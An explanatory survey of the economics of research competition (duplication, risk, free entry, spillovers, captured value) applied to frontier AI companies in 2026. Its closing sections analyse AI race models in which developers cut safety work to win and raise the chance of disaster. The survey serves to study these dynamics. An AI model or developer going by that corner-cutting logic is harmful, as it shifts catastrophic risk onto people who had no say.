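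Whitmeyer also studied contests in which the organiser decides how equally to divide a fixed amount of prize money. Under his assumptions about costs, moving money towards the top prizes raises average output and makes it riskier. An organiser who cares only about the best result may welcome some extra risk.

### Why rivals choose similar projects

The remaining bias in Dasgupta and Maskin's model is that the two firms choose projects that are too alike. Projects are arranged along a line, and the closer together two projects lie, the more they tend to succeed or fail together. Projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. When a firm moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the firm fails. Society benefits from this but the firm does not, so it moves too little (Proposition 2). The same is true for projects that simply succeed or fail, even when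 the winner does not capture the whole benefit (Proposition 3).

In a simple example, a problem has two possible approaches, exactly one of which is right. Approach A is right with probability 0.7 and approach B with probability 0.3. A solution is worth $100 million, each firm can try only one approach, and firms that succeed with the same approach split the prize.

If Ana and Ben both choose A, each expects $35 million. If Ana switches to B, she expects only $30 million, so she stays, and Ben stays for the same reason. The problem then gets solved 70% of the time, although it would be solved every time if one firm took each approach. Switching would lower Ana's expected earnings by $5 million and raise Ben's by $35 million, because he would no longer share the prize. She would switch if Ben paid her $6 million, but firms in a race rarely sign that kind of contract.

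Two firms both choose A only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. If each approach had a 50% chance, Ana would expect $25 million from joining Ben and $50 million from taking the other approach, so they would choose different approaches without any help.

This helps to explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee concluded that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that a risk-neutral firm would move as far from its rival as a planner wanted if doing so changed only the correlation. The bias they find arises because the unusual project costs more or, as with approach B, is less likely to work. Competing firms are therefore most likely to duplicate one another too much, and to neglect the alternatives, when one approach looks far better than the rest.

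Each of these biases also comes from a model that leaves out the others. The results on spending and risk assume that the two firms' outcomes are independent, while the result on similarity depends on the outcomes being correlated. Dasgupta and Maskin do not calculate the biases' combined effect, and they leave open whether the market spends too much on research overall.

### Whether more competition brings more variety

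Adding a third firm would widen the search in the example of approaches A and B. With two firms already on A and expecting $35 million each, the newcomer would expect about $23 million from joining them and $30 million from choosing B. It would choose B, so one of the firms would always find the solution. Less competition can also widen the search. A single company that owned both of the original teams would put one on each approach, since it would have no rival to take the prize from.

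Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, models research with many possible approaches, only one of which is right. All are equally likely to be right, but some cost more to try. There are no patents, so every firm that tried the right approach gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete. Several firms therefore try each cheap approach, while few or none try the expensive ones.

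In this model, tougher competition increases variety and reduces duplication. Suppose each firm earns 20 from its existing product, a sole innovator would earn 100, and each approach has a 10% chance of being right. Trying a neglected approach is worth 8 on average, because success replaces a profit of 20 with one of 100. If a price war cuts existing profits to 5, trying the approach is worth 9.5, so a firm might now pay 9 for it. The price war also makes copying a rival's approach less attractive. If it cuts what two innovators would earn from 40 each to 10 each, the average value of copying falls from 4 to 1.

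Letina found that mergers, by leaving fewer firms, tend to reduce both the variety and the duplication of research, unless the merged firm becomes more efficient. His motivating case was the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. It would have cut the number of suppliers of military aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The Department of Defense already paid for most of the innovation, so the main worry was that the department would lose an alternative approach to the problem.

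Letina still agrees with Dasgupta and Maskin that the market often explores too little. In a large class of his models, firms selling identical products always try too few ways of cutting production costs. He recommends subsidizing projects with high costs and high potential payoffs. But he considers some duplication useful, because two firms that both have the innovation will compete and keep prices down.

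In other models, the results depend heavily on the details of the market. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, discuss an earlier result by Sah and Stiglitz. When firms sell identical products and compete on price, the total number of projects is the same however many firms there are, because each firm can run several projects. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz show that this no longer holds when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, or when they form a cartel. They also show that firms can diversify too much if starting down a path lets them block rivals from it, because a firm may then open a new line of research mainly to keep others out.

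*Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* argues that mergers can increase innovation by preventing duplicated work, especially when the firms' projects are highly correlated. A joint venture could prevent some of this duplication without a full merger. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler find in *Research Joint Ventures* that firms short of money can use one to avoid duplicate projects and spend the savings on new approaches. This helps most when competition is weak and outside finance is hard to get, conditions that hardly apply to the leading AI companies in 2026.

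Frontier AI seems closer to Letina's model than to one where firms can block each other's lines of research. Companies keep much of their research secret, and several can develop the same capability separately. If so, merging the leading companies would probably mean fewer approaches were tried, unless the new owner kept the teams working on different ones.

### Crowding into the most attractive problems

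So far the firms have all worked on one problem and chosen among approaches to it. Researchers also choose which problem to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study how researchers spread themselves over problems of different value. They assume a fixed number of researchers, so there cannot be too much research overall.

Suppose one problem is worth 100 and another 50. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving whichever problem they choose, and two working on the same problem have a 60% chance of solving it. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects to earn 30. A researcher who switched to the other would expect to earn 25, so neither switches. They produce 60 on average, but could produce 75 by working on different problems. The second researcher on the valuable problem adds 10 and earns 30, much as Ana earned 90 for adding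 10.

The crowding gets worse when researchers can return to a problem later. If nobody solves the valuable problem this year, somebody may solve it next year, so a planner has less reason to put everyone on it now. But an individual researcher gains little by leaving a good problem for others. Success also forces everyone else on the problem to find new work, and the winner bears none of that disruption.

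"Valuable" here means a high expected return per researcher, so it can describe easy, incremental problems as well as important ones. A company might therefore put too many people on a small improvement that is almost sure to sell.

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that a planner could produce up to about 20% more value with the same researchers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on an assumed distribution of values. It also excludes losses over time, which they expect to be much larger. The bias may not arise at all if researchers lose nothing by changing problems and do not duplicate one another's work.

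Stronger patents would not help, because a patent covers a solution, and the crowding occurs before anyone has found one. If someone owned the problem, they could limit how many people worked on it. Since nobody does, Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable or less feasible lines of research, perhaps with a levy on patent profits.

Their model assumes that innovators capture the same share of the value on every problem. *Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, a merger reduces investment in the most profitable project. Consumers gain if that project was profitable because the firms captured an unusually large share of its value, and they lose if the firms captured an unusually small share. In AI, for example, profit would be a poor guide to whether a coding assistant that customers pay for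 deserved more researchers than a safety method that anyone can copy.

### Dead ends that firms conceal

A firm that finds an approach does not work has learned something useful to its rivals, and it has good reason not to tell them. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, illustrate the difference rewards make with two stories from mathematics. In the Polymath Project, Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including many failed ideas, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, releasing an old paper every six months so colleagues would not guess what he was doing.

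In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms begin on a risky line of research that may turn out to be a dead end. They can switch to a safer line that offers a smaller but certain reward. Each firm can see when the other succeeds, but not when it hits a dead end or changes direction. So when one firm finds a dead end and switches to the safe line, its rival keeps wasting time on the risky one.

Secrecy can also make a firm give up on a good idea. Suppose Ana believes that the risky line has a 60% chance of being good. By the end of the year, Ben has a 50% chance of having found out, and he would announce a success but conceal a dead end. If he announces nothing, either the line is good and he has not got there yet (probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), or it is a dead end (probability 0.4). Ana's estimate that the line is good should fall to

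$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.4} \approx 43\%.$$

Leaving the race itself aside, she should now switch to the safe line if it is worth 50 and success on the risky line is worth 100. But Ben may be silent simply because he has found nothing. If he shared his failures, she could infer nothing about the risky line from his silence, so her estimate would stay at 60% and she would carry on.

Akcigit and Liu find that even a small reward on the safe line can cause large losses, because it gives a firm a reason to keep its rival working elsewhere. They propose that a third party collect instalments from the firms in advance and reward whoever promptly discloses a dead end.

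AI companies have the same motive to hide a training method that failed. Paying them to disclose it would be difficult. A method may fail because the idea is bad, the team made a mistake or the model was too small, and a rival who believed a mistaken report might abandon something that works. A payment scheme would probably have to pay for detailed records that others could check.

### Duplication among AI laboratories

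Mathematics provides a direct case of duplication. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture states, roughly, that certain algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently, and it is a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) describes the proofs as independent.

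The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought on a first reading that the two papers' techniques looked similar. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that both use a difficult compression step and end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field. Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so the OpenAI paper may still give mathematicians something new. Computers have checked both proofs, which means a second proof adds less as confirmation.

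One coincidence does not show that the companies duplicate each other too much. If a planner funded two independent teams, each with a 60% chance of success, both would succeed 36% of the time. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same point about science, where the question is whether simultaneous discoveries happen too often on average. But counting shared successes misses the cases in which two teams fail in the same way. The timing is also weak evidence, since a company with a proof nearly ready would hurry to publish once it saw a rival's.

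The evidence on people who use AI for research is better. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (July 2026), Hall reported that an MIT doctoral student and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system had solved the same problem with the same OpenAI model, though they used it in different ways. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. In contrast, another study it cites found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

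In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI helps a firm combine ideas from distant fields, but it helps rivals too, so each invention spends less time as the best on the market. Beyond some level of automation, a quick, modest improvement can be more profitable than a slow, radical one, so firms may become less adventurous. AI companies that automate their own research may also drift towards smaller steps if they respond in the same way, although the model describes firms in general.

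The leading companies sell similar products, all of them large language models that can write code and carry out tasks as agents. This could mean that the companies have crowded onto approach A, or that the alternatives are so unpromising that a planner would also have most teams working on language models. To tell which, one would need to know what projects each company considered and dropped, and why. The economic models that assume one project per firm could also be misleading here, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing can try many approaches at once, and most of them may never reach a product.

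## Whether the market does too much research or too little

Dasgupta and Maskin leave out two forces. New firms can join a race, which leads to too much research, and inventors keep only part of their discoveries' value, which leads to too little. Which force is stronger depends mostly on how large that part is.

### Entry until the profits are gone

Take again the problem in which each attempt costs 4 and yields a result worth anything from 0 to 100. The best of $n$ attempts averages $100n/(n+1)$, and a planner funds four. Now let any firm make one attempt, and let the firm with the best result collect its full value. Each of $n$ identical firms wins one time in $n$, so it expects

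$$\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{100n}{n+1}=\frac{100}{n+1}.$$

With four firms in the race, each spends 4 and expects to earn 20. A fifth firm would expect to earn 16.7, so it joins, although it raises the best result by only 3.3 on average. The other 13.3 is business stealing, which comes out of what the first four expected to earn. Firms keep joining until one more could not cover its costs, which happens when there are 24 firms, each expecting to earn exactly 4.

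The best result now averages 96, but the firms have spent 96 between them, so free entry leaves no net value, compared with 64 from the planner's four attempts. Economists call this rent dissipation, because the firms use up the whole value of the prize in trying to win it. A single company with the same reward and no possible rivals would fund exactly four attempts, since it gains nothing from merely shifting the win from one of its own attempts to another.

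If the winner keeps only a share $s$ of the value, each firm expects to receive $100s/(n+1)$, so fewer firms enter. The table assumes that a firm enters if it expects to at least break even.

| Captured share | Firms that enter | Average best result | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 96.0 | 96 | 0 |
| 50% | 11 | 91.7 | 44 | 47.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 80.0 | 16 | 64.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 50.0 | 4 | 46.0 |
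| Under 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20% the two forces cancel out, and the market makes four attempts, the same number the planner would choose. The firms break even, so all of the net value of 64 goes to their customers. The market does too little research at 10% and too much at 50%.

There is nothing special about 20%, however. If the largest possible value is $V$ and an attempt costs $c$, the planner stops at about $n+1=\sqrt{V/c}$, while firms keep entering until $n+1=sV/c$. The two agree when

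$$s=\sqrt{\frac{c}{V}}.$$

If an attempt cost 25 instead of 4, the winner would have to keep 50% for even one firm to enter. If the largest possible value were 2,500 times the cost of an attempt, keeping only 2% would be enough. A very large prize can therefore attract too many firms even when the winner keeps little of it.

Price competition changes the result again, because the winner then earns only its lead over the runner-up. That lead averages $100/(n+1)$, and each firm has one chance in $n$ of earning it, so each expects $100/[n(n+1)]$. The $n$th attempt adds the same amount, on average, to the best result, so four firms enter, which is the number the planner would choose.

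### Races against the clock

In that example, extra attempts improve the result. In a patent race, they make it arrive sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms that each spend a sum $x$ at the start and so buy a success rate $h(x)$, the chance per unit of time of making the discovery. Whoever makes it first takes the prize. If the prize is worth $W$ on the day somebody wins it, the interest rate is $r$ and the rivals' combined success rate is $a$, a firm expects a profit of

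$$\frac{W\,h(x)}{a+h(x)+r}-x.$$

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the interest rate is 10% a year. Each firm pays 10 for a success rate of 0.5 a year, so a firm working alone would take two years on average. The first firm's research has an expected value to society of 83 before costs. A second firm brings the average date of success forward by a year but adds only 7.6 to that value, less than the 10 it pays. A planner would therefore fund one firm. But the second firm expects to earn 45 before costs if it joins, and nine firms enter in all, reducing net value from 73 with one firm to about 8.

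In Loury's model, firms also choose how much to spend. Even if no new firm can enter, each one spends more than is best for society because it ignores the damage to its rivals' chances. If a laboratory must reach a certain size to work efficiently, free entry brings in too many firms, all smaller than that size.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed when the firms pay. Their firm pays a fixed cost $F$ to enter and then a running cost $x$ until somebody wins, so its expected profit is

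$$\frac{W\,h(x)-x}{a+h(x)+r}-F.$$

How a firm responds to competition depends on when it pays for research. In Loury's model, the firm commits to a fixed total at the start, so it spends less when it faces more rivals because the same amount buys a smaller chance of winning. In Lee and Wilde's model, the firm pays only until the race ends. It spends more when it faces more rivals because the race will probably end sooner, and it would not have to keep up the higher spending for as long. In both models, firms spend too much and too many enter.

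Frontier AI has costs of both kinds. A company can cut its spending on staff if a rival wins, but it can't easily escape a multiyear commitment to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. In both models, the winner also keeps the discovery's full value to society, which puts them in the top row of the table. Whether real firms capture close to that much is an empirical question.

### Measuring both forces at once

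When one firm does research, some firms learn from it and others lose customers to it. Many firms experience both effects, which makes them hard to separate. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close firms were in two ways. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the product market if they sell in the same industries. A firm gains when another firm that is close to it only in technology does more research, and loses when the other firm is close to it only in the product market.

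The technology measure runs from 0 to 1. If one firm has all its patents in chips and another has half in chips and half in displays, they score 0.71. For each firm, Bloom and his co-authors added up every other firm's accumulated research spending twice, weighted once by this score and once by closeness in the product market. They compared both totals with the firm's market value, patents, productivity and own research.

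A boom could raise research and productivity together without either causing the other. One study therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter what research costs a firm. It found that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with more firms and another 14 years of data.

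| | 2013 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 705 | 1,985 |
| Data run to | 2001 | 2015 |
| Social return | 55% | 58% |
| Private return | 21% | 14% |

A social return of 58% means that one more dollar in a firm's stock of research raises the economy's yearly output by 58 cents. The 2019 calculation is

$$\text{social}=2.345\times(0.015+0.231)=0.577,$$

$$\text{private}=2.345\times(0.015+0.5\times0.086)=0.136.$$

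The 2.345 is the median firm's output divided by its stock of research. A 1% increase in research raises the output of the firm that does it by 0.015%, raises output by 0.231% through what firms with similar technology learn, and lowers the market value of the firm's product rivals by 0.086%. The 0.5 is an assumption that half of that fall reflects lost output and the rest lower prices.

Of the private return of about 14 cents, roughly 10 come from business stealing and fewer than 4 from the firm's own higher productivity. Business stealing is therefore most of a firm's incentive to do research. But it is much less than the 54 cents that go to firms with similar technology, so the market still does too little research. This conclusion does not depend on the assumed 0.5. If all of the rivals' loss were lost output, the private return would be 24 cents, still less than half the social return.

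In the example, at a captured share of 10%, a second attempt would add 16.7 for society and earn the firm 3.3, a ratio of five to one. At 20%, the next attempt would add exactly what it earned. At 100%, it would earn 25 times what it added. The average US firm in the 2019 study, with a ratio of about four to one, is much closer to the 10% row than to the patent-race models.

An average can hide firms or industries in which the ratio is reversed. The calculation treats all firms as equally large and equally connected, but Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches where fewer other firms can learn from them. All the firms were publicly traded and had applied for a patent by 2006, long before the present AI companies existed. The measure of social return covers only output, so it leaves out harms to the public.

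Lucking and colleagues found that both returns in 2015 were close to their 1985 levels. The estimates based on market values shifted temporarily around the dot-com boom. From 1995 to 2004, the benefits from other firms' technology looked 48% larger than in the late 1980s, and the damage from product rivals looked 38% smaller. Lucking and colleagues attributed these changes to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms. Anyone who used AI companies' share prices to measure spillovers in 2026 could have the same problem.

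They also found that since 1995 firms have tended to do more research when their product rivals do more, and that this tendency has strengthened. This fits Lee and Wilde's model better than Loury's. Firms can therefore push one another to do more research, as in a race, and still do too little in total.

### What innovators keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used profits to estimate how much of the gain from new technology innovators keep. If they kept most of it, their profits would rise along with productivity, but if competitors copied them, prices would fall and customers would get the gains. In a 2004 working paper he estimated that US innovators had kept 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War, a figure that Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) called astounding. The revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (2005),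 added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion for 1948 to 2001.

Such a small share is less surprising once we account for how imitation erodes profits over time. Suppose a design is worth $100 million a year for thirty years. Its inventor keeps 10% of the value in the first year, and imitation cuts that share by a fifth each year after that. The inventor collects about $50 million of the $3 billion total, or 1.7%.

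We can't put 2.2% into the table and conclude that nobody should do research. Nordhaus's total covers all technological progress, including ideas from universities and improvements that no firm tried to sell, so the captured share of a typical commercial project is probably higher. The share that balances the two forces also falls as the prize grows, so even at 2.2% a market could do too much research if the prize were several thousand times the cost of an attempt.

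Investors may also misjudge how much of an innovation's value companies will keep. According to Cafe Hayek, Nordhaus hinted that excessive optimism explains why innovators work for so little. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work, suggests that investors' overestimates of this share caused part of the technology bubble of the 1990s. Nordhaus's title calls this error the "alchemist fallacy", because an alchemist who can make gold stays rich only until others learn how and the price of gold collapses.

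Such mistakes can do some good. In the example, firms that knew they would keep only 2% would not enter. If they wrongly expected 20%, four would enter, the number the planner wants. The investors would lose 14.4 on average, their customers would gain 78.4, and society would be 64 better off, at least until the investors learned from their mistake.

### Average returns and the last dollar

In 2020 the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the average return on research across the whole economy. If a country spends 2.7% of its income on research each year and research raises productivity by 1.8% a year, then each dollar buys a lasting gain of about 67 cents a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that gain is worth about $13 today. Allowing for delays and the cost of new equipment lowers the figure, but they found it hard to get an average return below about $4 per dollar. The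 estimate needs no separate adjustment for business stealing, because a sale that moves from one firm to another doesn't change total output.

Lucking and colleagues derive much the same ratio from a growth model:

$$\text{social return}=\frac{\text{productivity growth from new ideas}}{\text{research spending as a share of output}}.$$

It gives a figure close to the 58% they found using individual firms, which makes both estimates more believable. But their version leaves out duplicated research because economists disagree about how much there is, and this is a serious omission for anyone interested in research races.

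More research also may not be worth paying for even when the average return is high. When the winner keeps half the value in the example, eleven firms spend 44 and produce a result worth 91.7, about $2.08 for each dollar. The eleventh firm adds 0.76 at a cost of 4, or 19 cents on the dollar. Someone who knew only the average would recommend a subsidy, but a planner would stop seven of the firms from entering. Jones and Summers show that research as a whole has returned much more than it cost, but whether AI companies should do more of it depends on what the next dollar would achieve.

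### How long a lead lasts in 2026

Falling prices suggest that an AI company can't charge a premium for the same capability for long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the drop was much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

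Part of this drop comes from cheaper ways of running models, so a developer's profit on each answer may have fallen less than the price. Developers can also keep charging a premium if they keep replacing their best model, so the falling price of old capabilities is a problem mainly for a company that stops making new ones.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also limit the premium. In early December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was some months behind the leading closed models. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, any firm with enough chips can sell access to it, and the price of that capability moves towards the cost of running the model.

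Whether a few months of high prices is a fair reward depends on how the followers catch up. If they would have reached the same level independently six months later, the leader gave society the capability six months early and was paid for about six months. That is close to the price-competition case, in which the reward matches the contribution. If the followers caught up by copying the leader, society might have waited years without the leader, and six months of profit would be too little.

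The leading company has changed over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely seen as the strongest model in 2023, while in November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second. But very few companies have ever led, and the tests cover only models that outsiders can use.

The companies' accounts are harder to interpret. Anthropic came close to covering its operating costs in the first half of 2026. A firm would roughly break even if the research race had used up all its profits, but so would a successful young company that spent everything it earned on growth. Even large losses would not prove there was too much research, since customers might be gaining more than investors lost.

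CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think-tank discussion paper drawing on dozens of interviews, finds meaningful concentration among both chip suppliers and model developers. Deals in which suppliers and customers finance one another may increase that concentration, and so may companies that own several stages of production. But the paper leaves open whether "good enough" commoditised AI will take a large part of the market. If it does, the best model would be worth much less to its owner.

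The same paper reports that chip companies have a clearer route to profit than model developers and have already earned a great deal from the boom. Their profit affects how much research gets done. Suppose that a quarter of the cost of 4 in the example is the chip supplier's profit. Each attempt then uses resources worth only 3 to society, so a planner would fund five attempts instead of four. The firms still pay 4 per attempt, so they stop sooner than they should.

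Developers can raise the share of the benefits they capture by restricting access. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, argue that developers restrict it more than a planner would, because they keep the profit while many of the benefits of openness go to other people. On their index of how far a model resembles a public good, OpenAI fell from 0.86 with GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 with GPT-4 in 2023. The exact scores mean little, since Zhang and Zhang chose the index's components and weighted them equally. But the direction is right, because OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, while it sold access to GPT-4.

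The market looks more like price competition among a few firms than a race for one prize. If it stays that way, the largest shortfall should be in research that rivals can copy quickly, because the developer gets paid for only a small part of its value. Spending to gain a lead that customers will pay for may be about right, or too high where several companies are racing to reach the same point a few weeks before their rivals. These conclusions don't account for any risk of catastrophe, which would lower the amount of research a planner wanted.

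### If one lead became permanent

All this evidence comes from a period when followers kept catching up. They might stop if AI did most AI research. The company with the best model would then do the best research and build an even better model, so its rivals would fall further behind with each round. The first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, might never lose its lead.

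*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in older models, such as Loury's and Lee and Wilde's, past research does not affect a firm's present chance of success. No firm can pull ahead, so they all compete hard until one wins. In the paper's own model, experience counts, and a follower gives up even when its chance is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way of jumping ahead.

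A small change to the growth equation in Lucking and colleagues shows what a permanent lead would require. In their equation, the stock of ideas $A$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\alpha A^{-\beta}R,$$

where $R$ is research effort, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that a developer with more ideas has more capable AI, so that $R=A^{k}$. The growth rate becomes $\alpha A^{k-\beta}$.

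If $k$ is larger than $\beta$, the developer with more ideas grows faster and the gap widens. If $k$ is smaller, the follower catches up. Lucking and his co-authors find that a $\beta$ of about 1 fits the history of the US economy. With that value, a leader with four times the follower's stock of ideas would grow twice as fast as the follower if $k$ were 1.5, but half as fast if $k$ were 0.5. Nobody knows $k$ for AI research, and $\beta$ could be quite different there than in the wider economy.

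The equation also leaves out computing power and copying, which has so far helped followers. CNAS cites economists who expect limits on chips and data centres to slow the effects of AI even if its capabilities keep improving exponentially. A follower with more chips might overtake a leader with better ideas. Secrecy would help the leader, because a company that used its strongest system only for its own research would give rivals nothing to copy. Its lead would also be missing from the public rankings, so the best public evidence that leads are short is least informative about the case in which one might last.

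If the lead did become permanent, the market's error would probably change over time. Before anyone had won, companies would compete for a single prize that the winner kept, and they would spend too much and move too fast. The prize would be so large that they would do this even if the winner captured only a small share of its value. Because few companies can afford to enter, the excess might come from each one spending more rather than from more companies. Once one company was clearly ahead, the others might give up. The leader would then have no business to steal from rivals, and if it kept only part of the value of further discoveries, it would do too little research.

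Companies and investors may also behave as if the prize were permanent when it is not. In the example, if each firm expected to keep the whole prize, 24 would enter at a total cost of 96. If the winner then kept only 20%, it would collect about 19 on average, and the firms together would lose about 77. Evidence that leads are short helps us estimate what companies are likely to earn, but companies decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn.

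A company may also overspend on beating its rival to market while neglecting safety research that competitors could use for free. Its total research budget would then look too large, even though its spending on safety was too small.

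## Races in which speed costs safety

In the races described so far, a company that hurried too much wasted money. If it saves time by skipping safety work, it can also cause harm, much of it to people who had no say in the decision. A company has only so many researchers, chips and months, and any it uses to finish sooner are unavailable for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, as do most models of AI races.

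Suppose that skipping a set of tests would raise the chance of Ana's company winning a $10 billion prize by five percentage points, which is worth $500 million to the company. It would also add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. Ana compares the $500 million with her company's expected loss of $200 million and skips the tests. She ignores the $10 billion expected loss to everyone else, which is the hazard externality. Society may not gain the full $500 million either, since most of it could be business stealing from Ben.

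### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

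A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Ana's capability is 0.3 higher than Ben's, both of them know it, and enmity is 0.5. If Ana chooses a safety level of 0.8, Ben gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by letting her win. He could beat her by cutting his own safety to just under 0.5, which would give him almost 0.5, so he would do that. Ana has to lower her safety until Ben no longer gains by undercutting her. This happens at 0.6, where he gets 0.3 either way. In general, if the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, its safety level is

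$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Ana wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, the chance would be 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

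| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when nobody knows anything. If capabilities run from 0 to $\mu$, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. The gain and the loss balance when

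$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

A team with four rivals expects to suffer from its own carelessness only one time in five, so it takes more risk than a team with one rival.

Risk rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because they can then cut safety where doing so helps them most. A team that knows it is weak will gamble on less safety, and two teams that know they are nearly level will each cut it to get ahead of the other. A team without this knowledge has to choose one safety level for every situation.

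Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

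Nobody knows how to measure $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the formulas are more useful for comparing policies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little.

### When it helps to know a rival's position

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two competitors have performance levels $k_1$ and $k_2$, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

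$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. If Ana is ahead by 0.1, she wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 73% when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that when competitors can see each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less, and those who are close cut safety drastically. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues found the same when enmity between competitors is high. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because a small cut in safety adds little to the chance of winning and only very close rivals find it worthwhile. Competitors who cannot see each other always have to allow for a close race, so they keep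 taking risks.

The wartime race for the atomic bomb shows the harm that can come from not knowing a rival's prospects. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

Learning that a rival is far behind is reassuring only if the rival accepts being behind. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap between leader and laggard in that model lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

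For AI companies, publishing test results is therefore not clearly good or bad for safety. The leading companies are close together, which is the dangerous case, but in the 2026 market a small lead does not win everything. If companies believed that the first AGI would give its owner a permanent lead, publishing test results could do more harm.

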